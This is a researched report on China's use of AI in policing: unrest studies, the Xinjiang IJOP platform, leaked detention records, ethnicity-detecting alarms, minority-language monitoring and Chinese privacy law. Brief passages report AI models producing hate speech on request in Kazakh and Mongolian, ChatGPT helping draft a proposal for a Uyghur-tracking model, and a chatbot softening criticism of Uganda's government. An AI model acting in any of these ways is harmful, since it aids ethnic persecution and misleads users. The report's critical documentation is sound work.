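But something else, such as a change in the local economy, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather to predict unrest. On days with unrest elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm can affect whether people also gather locally, but it has no obvious connection with the police's software budget. When the researchers counted only the unrest predicted this way, the effect on purchases was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

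Whether these purchases reduced unrest is harder to tell, because the police buy most where they expect trouble, and a simple comparison could make the technology look useless or even harmful. Beraja and colleagues instead measured how unrest in each prefecture responded to weather that tends to bring people outdoors. Where the police had bought one standard deviation more facial recognition, such weather had about a quarter less effect on unrest. Where they had also bought many high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by at least half. Cameras without the software made no difference, and neither did AI bought by hospitals, schools and other non-police bodies.

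These comparisons make a causal effect plausible without proving it. Unlike the weather, the purchases were not random, and a prefecture that buys a lot of facial recognition may also control protest in ways that the data don't capture. The result held up when Beraja and colleagues controlled for local income, population and government revenue and, in one test, police hiring. Its statistical strength is modest, however. The basic estimate is significant only at the looser 10 per cent level, although it reaches the usual 5 per cent level with all the main controls included.

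The study also counts only the unrest that reached the news. If the police who bought AI also got better at keeping protests out of the news, the technology would seem to prevent more unrest than it did. The researchers found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which censors probably treat differently, so censorship is unlikely to explain the whole effect. They do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability, and their data predate language models.

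Police forces also hired fewer new officers a year after buying the technology, and more of the recruits went into desk jobs. This suggests that the police were actually using the equipment.

The suppliers gained too. A company that won its first police contract after a period of unrest registered about ten more software products over the next two years than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49 per cent. About half of these were for commercial customers. The company's chance of starting to export roughly tripled. These companies had not been growing faster beforehand, which supports the view that the contracts caused these gains, although Beraja and colleagues could not completely rule out that the police had picked firms with better prospects. The number of products is also a poor measure of their quality.

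If the study is right, police AI helps the Party keep control and helps Chinese companies compete abroad. Beijing would therefore lose a good deal by restricting it, which is a reason to be especially doubtful of any promise to do so.

### The official case

Chinese officials describe the same technology as a public service. *AI-empowered safety* (2026), an article in the state-run magazine Beijing Review, reports that criminal cases fell by 12.8 per cent in 2025 and calls AI a main driver of the country's growing safety. In Wuxi, a city near Shanghai, police robots warn riders who are not wearing helmets and help coordinate traffic with the signals. Robot dogs dispose of explosives, which keeps officers out of danger. Anti-fraud software looks for warning signs such as frequent video calls from unknown accounts.

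The fall in crime may be real, but the magazine gives no evidence that AI caused it. It does not compare cities that use these systems with cities that do not. The number of recorded cases also depends on what people report and what the police choose to register. The article also uses a broad definition of safety, which includes police investigations of more than 170 cases of online rumours made with AI in the first half of 2026.

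The claims about finding people are easier to believe. *People's Public Security News*, the newspaper of the Ministry of Public Security, reported in 2020 that Hangzhou's police system recognised a fugitive in the street and officers arrested him within 17 minutes. *SoK* (2021), a survey of ways to defeat face recognition, cites a trade-press report that Chinese police used the technology to find someone who had been abducted as a child 30 years earlier. The New York Times reported that companies at the 2025 conference also emphasised missing children and identity fraud, while offering to target people the authorities regard as potential troublemakers.

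A system that finds a fugitive in 17 minutes can find a petitioner just as fast. Whether the same equipment is used for public benefit or political control depends on who is on the list.

### Where performance falls short

The best evidence of how well police AI works comes from cases of finding a particular person, such as the Hangzhou arrest. According to Ryan and colleagues, after the 2022 "White Paper" protests against China's Covid-19 restrictions, police traced and visited even protesters who had covered their faces and had no contact with officers at the scene. NetAskari recalls that on reporting trips to sensitive regions, plain-clothes police were sometimes waiting at the station or airport. Neither account shows how much AI contributed, since phone records and ticket purchases can also reveal where someone is.

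Claims that software can read emotions or tell who is about to cause trouble have far less support. Panyu Prison, in the southern city of Guangzhou, introduced a roll-call system that flagged prisoners who seemed angry, and a psychologist would then intervene. Ryan and colleagues describe the prisoners as "supposedly" angry and cite no test of the system's accuracy.

Companies' figures about their own systems need particular care. Liyanage, who relied largely on company material, reports that Megvii, a Chinese face-recognition company, searches a database of 10 billion faces. That is more than the number of people alive, so the figure can only be a count of images, if it is accurate at all.

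Ordinary failures are common too. NetAskari reports that many officers lacked the training to enter data properly, that records can arrive late and that face-recognition cameras sometimes fail. The Zhangjiakou police system was so badly secured that a stranger could open it in a browser.

An error-prone system can do a great deal of harm if officers have to obey it. Early versions of the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, the police data system in Xinjiang, wrongly classed some people as high risk. Police were under orders to follow it without question, according to Ryan and colleagues.

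## How has AI been used in Xinjiang and against other minorities?

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) sent officials in Xinjiang the names of people to investigate, and many of those people ended up in detention. AI probably played a smaller part in this than the platform's reputation suggests. Most of the flags that outsiders have been able to examine came from simple rules applied to a huge store of personal data. AI mattered more for recognising faces and number plates. Officials decided what happened to each person.

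Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) is the most detailed account. In early 2018 the organisation obtained the phone app that police and other officials used to communicate with the platform. Cure53, a security company in Berlin, reverse-engineered the app to find out what data it collected and what tasks it set. A person who knew the app recognised screenshots of it.

The analysis covers a single version, from November 2017, and the researchers never logged in or connected to the police servers. It is strong evidence of what officials had to do, but much weaker evidence of how the central computer chose people, because that system remains "largely a black box".

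### What the platform collected

China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state-owned military contractor, announced in March 2016 that it had won a contract for a system to predict terrorism from people's everyday behaviour. Procurement documents list some of the data sources: street cameras, devices that log nearby phones and computers, checkpoints, and visitor registers at schools and housing compounds. The app's code points to others, including parcel deliveries, electricity meters and petrol stations. From July 2016, drivers in Xinjiang had to swipe an identity card to buy petrol, while a camera read the number plate.

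Officials gathered much of the remaining information in person. From 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 people from government offices, state companies and public institutions to visit households regularly. Under a later scheme, officials stayed in the homes of Turkic Muslims. The app's forms covered a resident's height, blood type, political affiliation, bank account, car and relatives. Separately, the authorities took DNA samples, fingerprints and iris scans from everyone aged 12 to 65.

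Much of the behaviour the platform flagged was lawful. It picked out people who used an unusual amount of electricity, carried a phone registered to someone else, left their home district without permission or stayed abroad "for too long", a limit that no Chinese law defines. Officials also had to look out for people who avoided their neighbours, seldom used the front door or had any of 51 listed internet tools, including WhatsApp.

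Some people came under suspicion because of a relative's behaviour. The app had one category for relatives of people who had just opened a new phone account and another for relatives of people the platform was already monitoring, so a flag on one person could lead to flags on others in the family.

Human Rights Watch found that most of these triggers did not mention ethnicity or religion, and that the platform apparently collected data on everyone in Xinjiang. International Campaign for Tibet's *Long march to perfecting the state of surveillance in China* (2020), which summarises ChinaFile's research, describes surveillance in Xinjiang as designed to target Uyghurs as a group. These findings are compatible because a rule about phone calls abroad can formally apply to everyone and still mainly affect a minority with relatives in Turkey or Kazakhstan, especially if officials act on it only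 when the person is Muslim.

### From a flag to a police report

If a woman in Kashgar, a city in southern Xinjiang, uses more electricity than usual one month, the platform sends an alert to a local official's phone with her meter reading and the dates. The official visits her and chooses an explanation from a menu: she bought new appliances, is renovating, is a farmer, has tools with no reasonable household use, or has no explanation.

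The official then records whether the police should investigate further, and why. The app logs the official's location and sends the answers to the central system. For other kinds of flag, the official also has to check the resident's phone for foreign software and record her bank details, her contacts abroad and the people she travels with.

If the police put her on a watch list, she may find out at a checkpoint, where equipment can recognise her by her identity card or face. Some checkpoints also have "data doors", which read identifying codes from her phone without her knowledge. The app's code contains three instructions for officers who meet a listed person: collect information, hold the person for questioning, or make an immediate arrest.

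Former residents described such alarms. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim moved around freely for a week after leaving a police detention centre. Then an orange alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall. He told officers that the police had released him because he was innocent, but they advised him to stay away from public places because the list changed every day.

ChinaFile's *‘Because There Were Cameras, I Didn’t Ask Any Questions’* (2020) describes a similar case, that of Vera Zhou, a student at the University of Washington. She had learned to get past mall checkpoints outside her own police precinct by claiming to have forgotten her identity card and acting like a wealthy Han student. One day in the summer of 2019, she forgot to pretend and set off the alarm when she scanned her card and looked into the camera.

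Officials could in principle use the home visit to correct the platform's mistakes, but they had good reason to be harsh. The app scored their performance, and officials judged disloyal were also detained in the campaign, with those from ethnic minorities at particular risk. An official might have to answer later for clearing a suspect, but ran little risk by referring an innocent person to the police.

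### Which parts were AI?

| Task | Method | Who or what made the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging unusual electricity use, a borrowed phone or a long absence | Apparently fixed rules applied to joined databases | Officials who set the rules |
| Recognising a person at a checkpoint | Identity card, phone codes or face recognition | Software, using a police watch list |
| Following a car | Number-plate recognition | Software |
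| Explaining a flag | Home visit and questionnaire | Local official |
| Detention or release | Police questioning and official evaluation | Officials, under orders from above |

Human Rights Watch concluded that much of the platform worked through simple conditional rules, such as an instruction to investigate any driver who is not the car's registered owner. The central system may also have used more advanced analysis, but the researchers could not tell, and they suspected that officials had exaggerated its sophistication.

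The app contained face recognition, which compared a person's face with the photograph on an identity card. It also contained code from Face++, a Megvii product, for logging officials in, but that code did not work. Megvii denied any connection with the platform.

AI was used more directly in software that sorted faces by ethnicity. Ordinary face recognition looks for a particular person, but an ethnicity classifier is trained on labelled photographs to predict a stranger's ethnic group, so a camera can trigger an alarm about someone with no police record. In December 2020 IPVM, an American publication on video surveillance, found an internal report from the Chinese technology company Huawei about a 2018 test of Megvii's software. A "Uyghur alarm" was among the functions that passed. Huawei said this was only a test, and Megvii said it did not design its products to target ethnic groups.

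Police elsewhere had gone beyond testing. The New York Times reported in 2019 that police in Sanmenxia, a city in central China, had used software 500,000 times in a single month to check whether residents were Uyghurs. Tatlow and Feng quote "Identification of Non-Han Persons Including an Independent Alarm" as one of the terms that led researchers to surveillance contracts in more recent purchasing records. These sources don't show how accurate such alarms are, but even a perfectly accurate one would discriminate, since its purpose is to treat people differently because of their ethnicity.

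### What the leaked documents add

The app's code shows how a case began. For the outcomes, the best evidence is in three sets of leaked documents.

The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published the first set, the China Cables, in November 2019. According to one of its internal bulletins about the IJOP, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious from 19 to 25 June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the official name for the camps, and placed another 706 in criminal detention and 2,096 under preventive surveillance.

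Nearly two thirds of the people flagged that week were sent to a camp. This fits the charge that officers followed the platform's output with little scrutiny, although the bulletin does not explain how they reached each decision. Specialists in classified Chinese documents examined the China Cables for the consortium and judged them authentic based on their format and language. The Chinese embassy in London called the documents a fabrication.

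The second document, the Aksu list, names more than 2,000 people detained in Aksu prefecture, in western Xinjiang, between 2016 and 2018 after the platform flagged them. Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster funded by the American government, gave the list to Human Rights Watch, which published an analysis in December 2020. The reasons for detention include switching off a phone repeatedly, having "unstable thoughts" and being born after the 1980s. Only about a tenth of the entries mention terrorism or extremism.

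One entry on the list concerns a woman whom Human Rights Watch calls Ms T. The platform flagged her for links to a "sensitive" country because she had received four calls from a foreign number in March 2017, and officials sent her to a camp. The entry records the length of the calls to the second. When researchers dialled the number, Ms T's sister answered. This is unusually strong evidence that the entry is authentic, since a forger would have needed to know about a private family connection. The sister later heard that Ms T had left the camp and was working in a factory.

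The Xinjiang Police Files, published in May 2022, are the largest of the three sets. An anonymous hacker took them from police computers in two counties and gave them to Adrian Zenz, a German researcher at the Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation in Washington. They include speeches by senior officials and more than 2,800 photographs of detainees, the youngest aged 15. According to the records, more than 12 per cent of adults in Konasheher county, near Kashgar, were in a camp or prison in 2017 and 2018.

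Zenz's employer campaigns against communist governments, so independent checks of the files matter. The BBC, Der Spiegel and other media organisations examined them before publication. Reporters matched names and identity numbers to people whose relatives abroad had reported them missing, and experts found that data embedded in the photographs fitted the claimed dates and places. These checks make wholesale forgery very unlikely, though nobody outside China could verify every record.

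The three leaks come from different sources and describe the same practices, but they cover only parts of Xinjiang and mostly the years 2016 to 2018.

### The UN assessment

The UN human rights office's assessment of Xinjiang, published on 31 August 2022, found "serious human rights violations" in the government's campaigns against terrorism and extremism. *Breaking down the UN's Xinjiang report*, an explainer by the Geneva advocacy group ISHR, highlights the finding that restrictions imposed under these campaigns had a "discriminatory component" affecting Uyghurs and other mainly Muslim communities.

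The UN human rights office cited both arbitrary detentions and wider restrictions on rights "enjoyed individually and collectively" when it concluded that China's conduct "may" amount to crimes against humanity (quoted in General, 2022, *Long-awaited UN report on human rights abuses in Xinjiang*). Surveillance is relevant both as one of those restrictions and as a means of choosing whom to detain.

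The word "may" is important in that conclusion, because OHCHR is not a court and reached no verdict. Nor did it accuse China of genocide, unlike the American government, which did so in January 2021. Its conclusion still carries more weight than a campaign group's, because the office answers to the UN's member states, including China.

### China's answer

Beijing presents its policy in Xinjiang as a successful defence against terrorism. In a 2019 white paper, it said it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists there since 2014. It credits the camps, which it calls vocational schools, with drawing people away from extremism, and it cites the absence of attacks since 2016. The Chinese diplomat Jiang Duan told an audience in Geneva in 2019 that Xinjiang's experience "can be introduced to other countries", as quoted in *The Global Implications of China's "Ethnic Unity" Law* (Criner and Szadziewski,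 2026).

China's government rejected the UN assessment, saying it was based on lies by anti-China forces. It responded similarly to the Police Files, without addressing particular records.

The counter-terrorism argument has some merit. The attacks in Urumqi and Kunming killed dozens of civilians. Some Uyghurs also joined armed groups in Syria, so a government might reasonably look closely at people returning from there. The app covers some obvious security concerns, such as violent videos and the families of suicide bombers. If attacks really have stopped, the campaign may have prevented some.

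But the documents do not fit a search for terrorists. The word "terrorism" seems to appear on only one page of the app, a form for reporting phone searches. Human Rights Watch concluded that countering real violence was not a central aim of the platform. The weekly figures support that conclusion. Even if a hundred of the 24,412 people flagged in that June week had been planning an attack, more than 99 per cent of those flagged would not have been.

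Drawing on a leaked police database, Human Rights Watch reported in 2023 that police in Urumqi had searched 1.2 million phones nearly 11 million times over nine months for some 50,000 files they had listed as violent or terrorist. The files found on about 1,400 phones were mostly ordinary religious material, such as readings from the Quran. Less than a tenth contained violence. The search compared each file's digital fingerprint with the list, so the main fault was in which files the police had chosen to list.

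The evidence against the vocational training claim is even stronger. An order in the China Cables, signed by the region's top security official, required camp staff to prevent escapes, double-lock dormitory doors and leave no blind spots in the video surveillance. Instructions in the Police Files allowed guards to shoot people who tried to flee. The camps did teach Mandarin and some job skills, but these orders are inconsistent with a school that people could leave at any time.

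The absence of attacks is harder to judge, partly because the figures come from a government that tightly controls information about violence in Xinjiang. Even if they are accurate, so many measures began at about the same time that nobody can separate the platform's effect from that of mass imprisonment, street-corner police stations or travel controls. A government that detains a large part of a population will probably detain some dangerous people, but that does not show that flagging a woman for four phone calls made anyone safer.

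### Tibet, Inner Mongolia and recent purchases

Some of these methods came to Xinjiang from Tibet. When Chen Quanguo took over as Xinjiang's Party chief, he brought the street-corner "convenience police stations" that form a dense network across the region. Kondi writes that Tibet is widely regarded as the prototype for surveillance of minorities, and that the government expanded this surveillance in Xinjiang.

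Police in Tibet have built large databases of their own. *Weaponising Big Data*, by Turquoise Roof, a research network on Tibet, describes one built on American technology and links it to a campaign against even moderate religious expression and advocacy of language rights. It also describes AI systems that combine face recognition with monitoring of web browsing and apps. According to the research, many Tibetans have changed how they communicate, and some have stopped contacting one another entirely.

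*Digital Surveillance in Tibet* (Namgyal, 2026), a study for a think tank in New Delhi, examines purchases in Tibet and neighbouring areas. The purchases include AI-enabled command platforms, drones and robot dogs. The state-owned companies China Mobile and China Telecom supply much of the network. Kirti Monastery, in Sichuan province, is one of the most heavily guarded sites. After protests in 2008 and a wave of self-immolations in 2011, the authorities stationed hundreds of officials inside the monastery and installed cameras throughout the compound.

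Kondi's study for C4ADS includes 165,940 procurement records from Inner Mongolia, 112,077 from Xinjiang's regional government and 41,729 from Tibet. Another 21,572 come from the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a paramilitary organisation that also runs cities and businesses in the region. These totals cover government purchases of every kind, so they do not measure surveillance.

Researchers identified relevant contracts by searching for 165 Chinese terms, such as "facial recognition" and "big data", and keeping the records that contained at least two. Introvigne (2026) reports in *The Paper Trail of Repression* that this left 368 contracts in Xinjiang. Public security bureaus were the listed buyers in 55 of them, or about 15 per cent. This share is surprisingly low, given Kondi's general finding that police are the main buyers. Police may still have bought more than any other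 single kind of office, or other offices may have bought equipment that the police then used.

The search can pick up harmless contracts that contain two of the terms, and it may miss the most sensitive contracts because they may never appear on a government website. C4ADS therefore treats comparisons between regions as indicative only. The Xinjiang records begin in September 2020, long after the platform began operating. They are good evidence that authorities kept buying surveillance equipment after the government announced that the camps had closed, but they cannot show how officials chose people for detention in 2017.

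Kondi's most original finding may be that the records also show extensive surveillance in Inner Mongolia, even though Mongols are not among the "Five Poisons". The Party has long used this label for the groups it considers most threatening, including Uyghurs, Tibetans and democracy activists.

Some recent plans involve tracking Uyghurs outside Xinjiang. In October 2025 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, reported that it had banned an account apparently linked to a Chinese government body. The user had asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model", which would compare transport bookings with police records. OpenAI had no independent evidence that anyone had built the model. The proposed system closely resembles the IJOP's older travel checks, and ChatGPT's role was limited to helping with the writing.

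### Monitoring minority languages

Software trained mainly on Mandarin handles minority languages poorly, which gives minorities in China some protection from automated surveillance. State-backed researchers are working on software that handles these languages better. Ryan and colleagues describe language models for Uyghur, Tibetan and Mongolian that could help the authorities monitor what people write in those languages.

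Such models would add to existing automated censorship. Chinese platforms already use software to block obvious violations and pass jokes, coded language and borderline cases to human reviewers. Ryan and colleagues found that companies were still advertising in 2025 for reviewers with "political acumen", and a few asked for languages other than Chinese. A good language model could take over some of this work, and could search far more private or obscure writing than a small team of Uyghur speakers could read.

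The Ethnic Unity Law gives officials a new reason to want such tools. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's New Ethnic Unity Law*, China's legislature adopted it on 12 March 2026. It took effect on 1 July. Schools must now use Mandarin as the basic language of teaching, and parents may not instil ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. Foreigners outside China can in theory be held liable for undermining ethnic unity.

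Wei (2026) reports in *Why China’s ethnic unity law marks a shift towards assimilation* that Beijing's stated aim for the law is a stronger sense of "national community". Sarah Brooks, Amnesty International's deputy regional director, objects in the organisation's *China* (2026) that the law pushes Uyghurs, Tibetans and Mongolians towards an identity dominated by Han culture. Tibetan and Uyghur representatives asked governments at a UN meeting in June to press for its repeal, according to The Straits Times' *China’s new ethnic unity law legalising cultural ‘erasure’, minorities warn at UN* (2026).

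*AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* (Lopez and Ottinger, 2026), published by the newsletter ChinaTalk in November, analyses how AI might be used under the law. Article 15 promotes the digitalisation of minority languages, which could help people use their languages online but would also produce text that can be used to train monitoring software. Article 31 explicitly mentions AI and includes a duty to delete and report forbidden content. Article 52 requires local governments to strengthen "early warning" of risks in ethnic affairs, a task so large that officials will probably turn to AI.

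Some of these duties predate the new law. Since March 2020 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has required platforms to police content that "undermines ethnic unity". The new law also applies in homes and classrooms, where there is usually no platform to police content.

The technology appears to lag behind the law. When Lopez tested AI models, they still produced hate speech on request in Kazakh and Mongolian. Lopez and Ottinger see progress in the state's collection of minority-language data, but find that this progress has not reached the commercial models people use. The test shows weak safeguards in those products, but police may have better tools. A model that fails to refuse a request in Kazakh might also still be able to translate a Kazakh message for an officer.

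Besides deleting posts, such a model could write material that promotes the official idea of unity and compile reports on people whom the authorities want to watch. Lopez and Ottinger conclude that AI was already doing some of this before the law took effect. Eight UN human rights experts sent Beijing a detailed letter about the law in April 2026 but did not mention AI in any of their concerns.

### What outsiders cannot observe

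Nobody outside the government has published a close examination of any version of the IJOP's software newer than that of November 2017. The system may since have become better at prediction, merged with newer police systems or dropped some of its crudest rules. Outsiders do not know how many people it flags today, how often officers overrule it, or whether anyone deletes the data of people who have been cleared.

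The platform's links with the rest of China are also unclear. When the system lost track of someone, officials using the 2017 app could report that the person "has left Xinjiang". This option suggests a gap because, as Human Rights Watch points out, a platform connected to police databases in other provinces should already have had this information. The connection may have improved since then, but there is no comparable evidence that it has.

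Visitors to Xinjiang can see only part of this. Dake Kang of the Associated Press reported from the region in 2021 that many of the checkpoints and much of the razor wire had disappeared, but residents were still afraid to talk. Fewer checkpoints could mean that control had relaxed, or that cameras and databases had made some of the checkpoints unnecessary. Visitors cannot find out which by asking residents, who have no formal way to learn what the platform holds about them and could be punished for speaking freely.

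Estimates of detention today have similar limits. *Draft Ethnic Unity Law Intensifies Language and Cultural Repression of Uyghurs* (2025), from the US Congressional-Executive Commission on China, reports that mass detentions continue. This is likely, since many prison sentences from 2017 and 2018 were long. But without current court records or independent access to prisons, outsiders cannot say how many of today's prisoners the IJOP first flagged to police.

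## Is this a contradiction by China's own standards?

Chinese officials see no conflict between people-centred AI and the policing of Xinjiang. They rely on a human rights doctrine decades older than China's AI diplomacy. A critic who wants to show a contradiction has to use standards that China itself accepts, because judging Beijing by a Western idea of privacy shows only that the two sides disagree.

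### The case for Beijing

Lu Chuanying, a scholar at the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, traces the "people-centered" approach to AI back to *minben*, the ancient idea that the people are the foundation of a country and that the state should serve them. Lu's account appears in *China takes action to promote global AI cooperation and bridge digital divides*, an article from CGTN, China's state-run English-language news channel. Minben concerns what a ruler owes the population as a whole. A ruler who keeps people fed and safe has met the obligation, even if none of them can take him to court. The Party's motto, "serve the people", expresses much the same kind of obligation.

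Chinese doctrine also ranks rights. *The Communist Party of China and Human Rights Protection*, a 2021 white paper by the State Council Information Office for the Party's centenary, states that the "right to subsistence comes before any other right". The reasons are historical. The office estimates that before the Communists took power in 1949, about 80 per cent of Chinese people were constantly hungry or short of food and average life expectancy was 35. A December 2022 report published by China Daily adds colonial aggression after the Opium War as a second reason for putting subsistence and development first. A 2019 white paper went further and made "living a happy life" the primary human right, according to the text kept by the USC US-China Institute.

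Safety belongs near the top of this ranking. The State Council Information Office's *National Human Rights Action Plan of China (2026-2030)* (2026) commits the government to promoting "protecting human rights through security" around the world. *AI for good* (2023), a China Daily commentary reprinted by Asia News Network, applies this idea to AI by making public safety a precondition for developing it.

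The argument for surveillance follows easily. The 39 people killed in the 2014 Urumqi market bombing lost every right they had. If cameras and shared databases could have stopped the attackers, a state that refused to use them would have failed in its first duty. Compared with those deaths, being filmed on the way to market looks like a small burden on everyone else.

Western governments make similar trade-offs, though Beijing gives safety more weight and rejects foreign judgement. The State Council Information Office wrote in 2021 that human rights in China "should be judged only by the Chinese people", according to their "sense of gain, happiness and security".

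This is a respectable argument for street cameras and for software that finds fugitives or kidnapped children. It is much weaker when the police use the same equipment on people because of who they are.

### Who counts as "the people"?

The doctrine leaves more room for individual rights than its defenders sometimes suggest. In its 2021 white paper, the State Council Information Office says the Party gives equal attention to collective and individual rights. Lu also thinks AI must respect individual rights as well as promote collective wellbeing. Under the doctrine, an official therefore cannot dismiss a detainee's complaint just because most people are safer.

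The English phrase "people-centered" also translates two different Chinese slogans. In AI diplomacy it translates *yi ren wei ben*, where *ren* can mean any human being. In the human rights papers it usually translates *yi renmin wei zhongxin*, where *renmin* is a political term for the people as a body. In a well-known 1957 speech, Mao Zedong distinguished "the people" from their enemies and counted only those who supported building socialism as the people. An official who still thought this way could regard a separatist as outside the people whom the policy serves.

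That would remove the contradiction for separatists, but it would not justify treating Uyghurs in general as suspects. Mao's distinction depended on a person's politics, and the Party officially rejects ethnic discrimination. The State Council Information Office counts equality among all ethnic groups as one of the Party's achievements since 1949.

A collective reading can still allow some measures that affect one group more than others. If most attacks happen in southern Xinjiang, stationing more police there protects the local population, most of whom are Uyghurs. Searching phones for bomb-making videos is also defensible, even if most of the phones belong to Muslims. In both cases the police are responding to a danger and could explain it to the people affected.

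An alarm that goes off when a stranger's face looks Uyghur is different, because it doesn't respond to anything the person has done. Many of the reasons for detention in the leaked records, such as being born after the 1980s, also have nothing to do with conduct. To justify these, Beijing would have to argue that Uyghurs as such are dangerous, which its own doctrine forbids.

In its 2026 action plan, the State Council Information Office endorses "individual criminal responsibility" and promises to prevent unlawful restrictions on the spouses, children and parents of people involved in crimes. The promise is narrow, since it covers only "unlawful" restrictions and gives education, employment and social security as examples. But the Xinjiang police app had whole categories for the relatives of people under suspicion, and the principle behind the promise is hard to reconcile with a system that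 flags a man because of his brother's phone.

### What Chinese privacy law requires of the police

China's Personal Information Protection Law, which took effect in November 2021, covers the police. It classes biometric data, religious belief and records of a person's movements as sensitive, and allows their use only for a specific purpose and when there is sufficient need. Article 26 requires cameras and recognition equipment in public places to be necessary for public security and marked with clear signs. Article 34 forbids state bodies from handling more personal information than their legal duties require.

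The exceptions weaken these rules considerably. A company usually needs a person's consent to handle their data, but a police bureau can do so without consent to carry out a legal duty. State bodies must normally tell people when they handle their data, but Article 35 lifts that obligation when notice would interfere with official duties. The police can therefore argue that they need not tell people they are on a watch list.

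Enforcement is also uneven. A company that seriously violates the law can face a fine of 50 million yuan or five per cent of its annual turnover. When a state body violates it, Article 68 leaves it to the body's superiors or the data-protection authorities to correct the violation, and they can also discipline the officials responsible.

Beijing added two sets of rules in 2025. One is the State Council's regulations on public security video systems, in force since April, which limit who may install cameras in public places and ban them from hotel rooms, dormitories, toilets and changing rooms. State bodies may consult the recordings for law enforcement, within their legal powers and only as far as necessary. The police supervise the whole system, including the part they use themselves.

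The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and the Ministry of Public Security issued the second set of rules, on face recognition, which took effect in June 2025. A business may no longer make a face scan the only way to verify someone's identity if another method would work as well. Organisations that hold the face data of 100,000 or more people must register with the regulator. These are real protections against shops, landlords and employers, but they change little for someone the police are looking for.

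A 2023 draft of the face-recognition rules would have banned using the technology to analyse a person's race, ethnicity or religion, with exceptions that included national and public security. The final version omits this ban. A police bureau that uses an ethnicity alarm therefore has to meet only the general requirement that the use be necessary, and other officials decide whether it does.

The government's current plans fit this pattern. In the 2026 action plan, the State Council Information Office promises to act against large data leaks, excessive collection of personal information and the abuse of user profiles. The plan assigns the main responsibility to online platforms, and its section on personal information does not mention police databases.

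People in China can sue the police, and some do. The Administrative Litigation Law lets citizens challenge police actions such as fines and short detentions, and requires the police to prove that they acted lawfully. But the Supreme People's Court excludes actions that the police take under the Criminal Procedure Law, so people largely cannot sue over surveillance that forms part of a criminal investigation. Someone on a secret watch list would also have to find out about it before suing.

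China's best-known lawsuit over face recognition was against a zoo, and there is no comparably famous judgment against a police force. Guo Bing, a law lecturer, sued Hangzhou Safari Park in 2019 after it began requiring season-ticket holders to have their faces scanned. He won, and in 2021 the appeal court ordered the park to delete his face and fingerprint data and pay him 1,038 yuan.

The law does provide compensation for some abuses. According to the State Council Information Office, the state paid 373.1 yuan for each day of wrongful detention in 2021, up from 17.2 yuan in 1995. The office also says that every state organ has a legal obligation to respect human rights, a principle added to the constitution in 2004. However, Chinese courts do not strike down laws or police powers for violating the constitution. That review belongs to the legislature, which works under Party leadership.

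These privacy rules did not yet exist during the mass detentions of 2017, but the detentions conflict with the older Legislation Law, which allows only national statutes to authorise depriving people of their liberty. The Xinjiang authorities relied on regional regulations, which they amended to permit the centres only after the detentions had begun. There would be no conflict if trainees attended freely, as Beijing claims, but the leaked orders to camp staff make that very hard to believe. China therefore probably violated its own law when it detained these people, many of whose names came from the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP).

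### Promises on bias, language and mass surveillance

China's international promises on AI also came after the worst of the campaign in Xinjiang, so they can only conflict with what the police have done since. There is still much to examine, including purchases of surveillance equipment in minority regions and research on monitoring minority languages.

Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, argues that China's use of data and algorithms to police minorities contradicts two of its joint statements with other countries. In July 2025, the leaders of the BRICS countries called for respect for linguistic, cultural and ethnic diversity and for action against bias in AI systems. A year earlier, China and France had agreed that AI should make content available in ways that "respect linguistic plurality and cultural diversity". Wang wrote for the Jamestown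 Foundation, a Washington think tank, in March, while China's legislature was still debating the Ethnic Unity Law.

Wang's argument about bias is strong, since ethnicity alarms are biased by design. The argument about language is weaker. France and China were writing about access to content. A good Uyghur language model would improve that access, so China could keep its promise to France even if the police used the same model to read people's messages. In its 2026 plan, the State Council Information Office promises to "respect" the study and use of minority languages and to digitise them, while promoting standard Chinese everywhere.

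Wang also counts texts that China did not join, including a blueprint for the military use of AI that dozens of countries supported in Seoul in September 2024. China's refusal to join them is evidence about its priorities, but it does not show that China broke a commitment. Neither China nor the United States joined another declaration, produced at a later summit in Spain in early 2026.

Wang finds that Chinese plans, communiqués and speeches all stress sovereignty and cooperation between states, with little room for civil society. Wang's larger argument is that this repetition serves to make it seem normal to put a government's authority over digital services before international human rights standards. Exported models may have a similar effect. Wang cites a China Media Project study of a chatbot in Uganda built on a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The study found that the chatbot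 repeated Beijing's preferred account of China and softened criticism of Uganda's government.

If Wang is right about this, most of China's AI diplomacy is consistent with its domestic policy, because the diplomatic texts favour state control and the police practise it. Only the clauses on bias, diversity and privacy would contradict that policy, and they are a small part of what China has written.

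The 2021 UNESCO recommendation is the hardest text to reconcile with what the police do, because it has a clause against mass surveillance. Beijing could reply that "mass surveillance" has no agreed definition and that its police concentrate on listed individuals. The second point may be true of some city systems, but not of the IJOP, which apparently collected data on everyone in Xinjiang. Collecting that data would break a political commitment but not a law.

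### What do Chinese citizens think?

If only the Chinese people may judge human rights in China, their opinions matter by the doctrine's own standard. *Between security and convenience* (Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel, 2021) provides the most useful comparison. It surveyed 6,633 internet users in China, Germany, Britain and the United States in August and September 2019, and analysed the answers of the 6,099 who had heard of face recognition.

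| Share of respondents (per cent) | China | Britain | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept face recognition in general | 67 | 50 | 48 | 38 |
| Oppose it | 9 | 22 | 25 | 31 |
| Accept its use by government | 51 | 42 | 37 | 38 |
| Support surveillance by their own government | 52 | 47 | 38 | 40 |

Chinese respondents were the most favourable on every question, which helps Beijing's case, but their lead is much smaller on government use. Two thirds accepted the technology in general, but only about half accepted its use by government. Many unlocked their phones with it, and may have had that in mind when asked about the technology in general. Those who expected it to increase surveillance were less likely to accept it. Kostka and colleagues also cite a separate Chinese survey of 6,100 people, in which 83 per cent wanted more control over their data.

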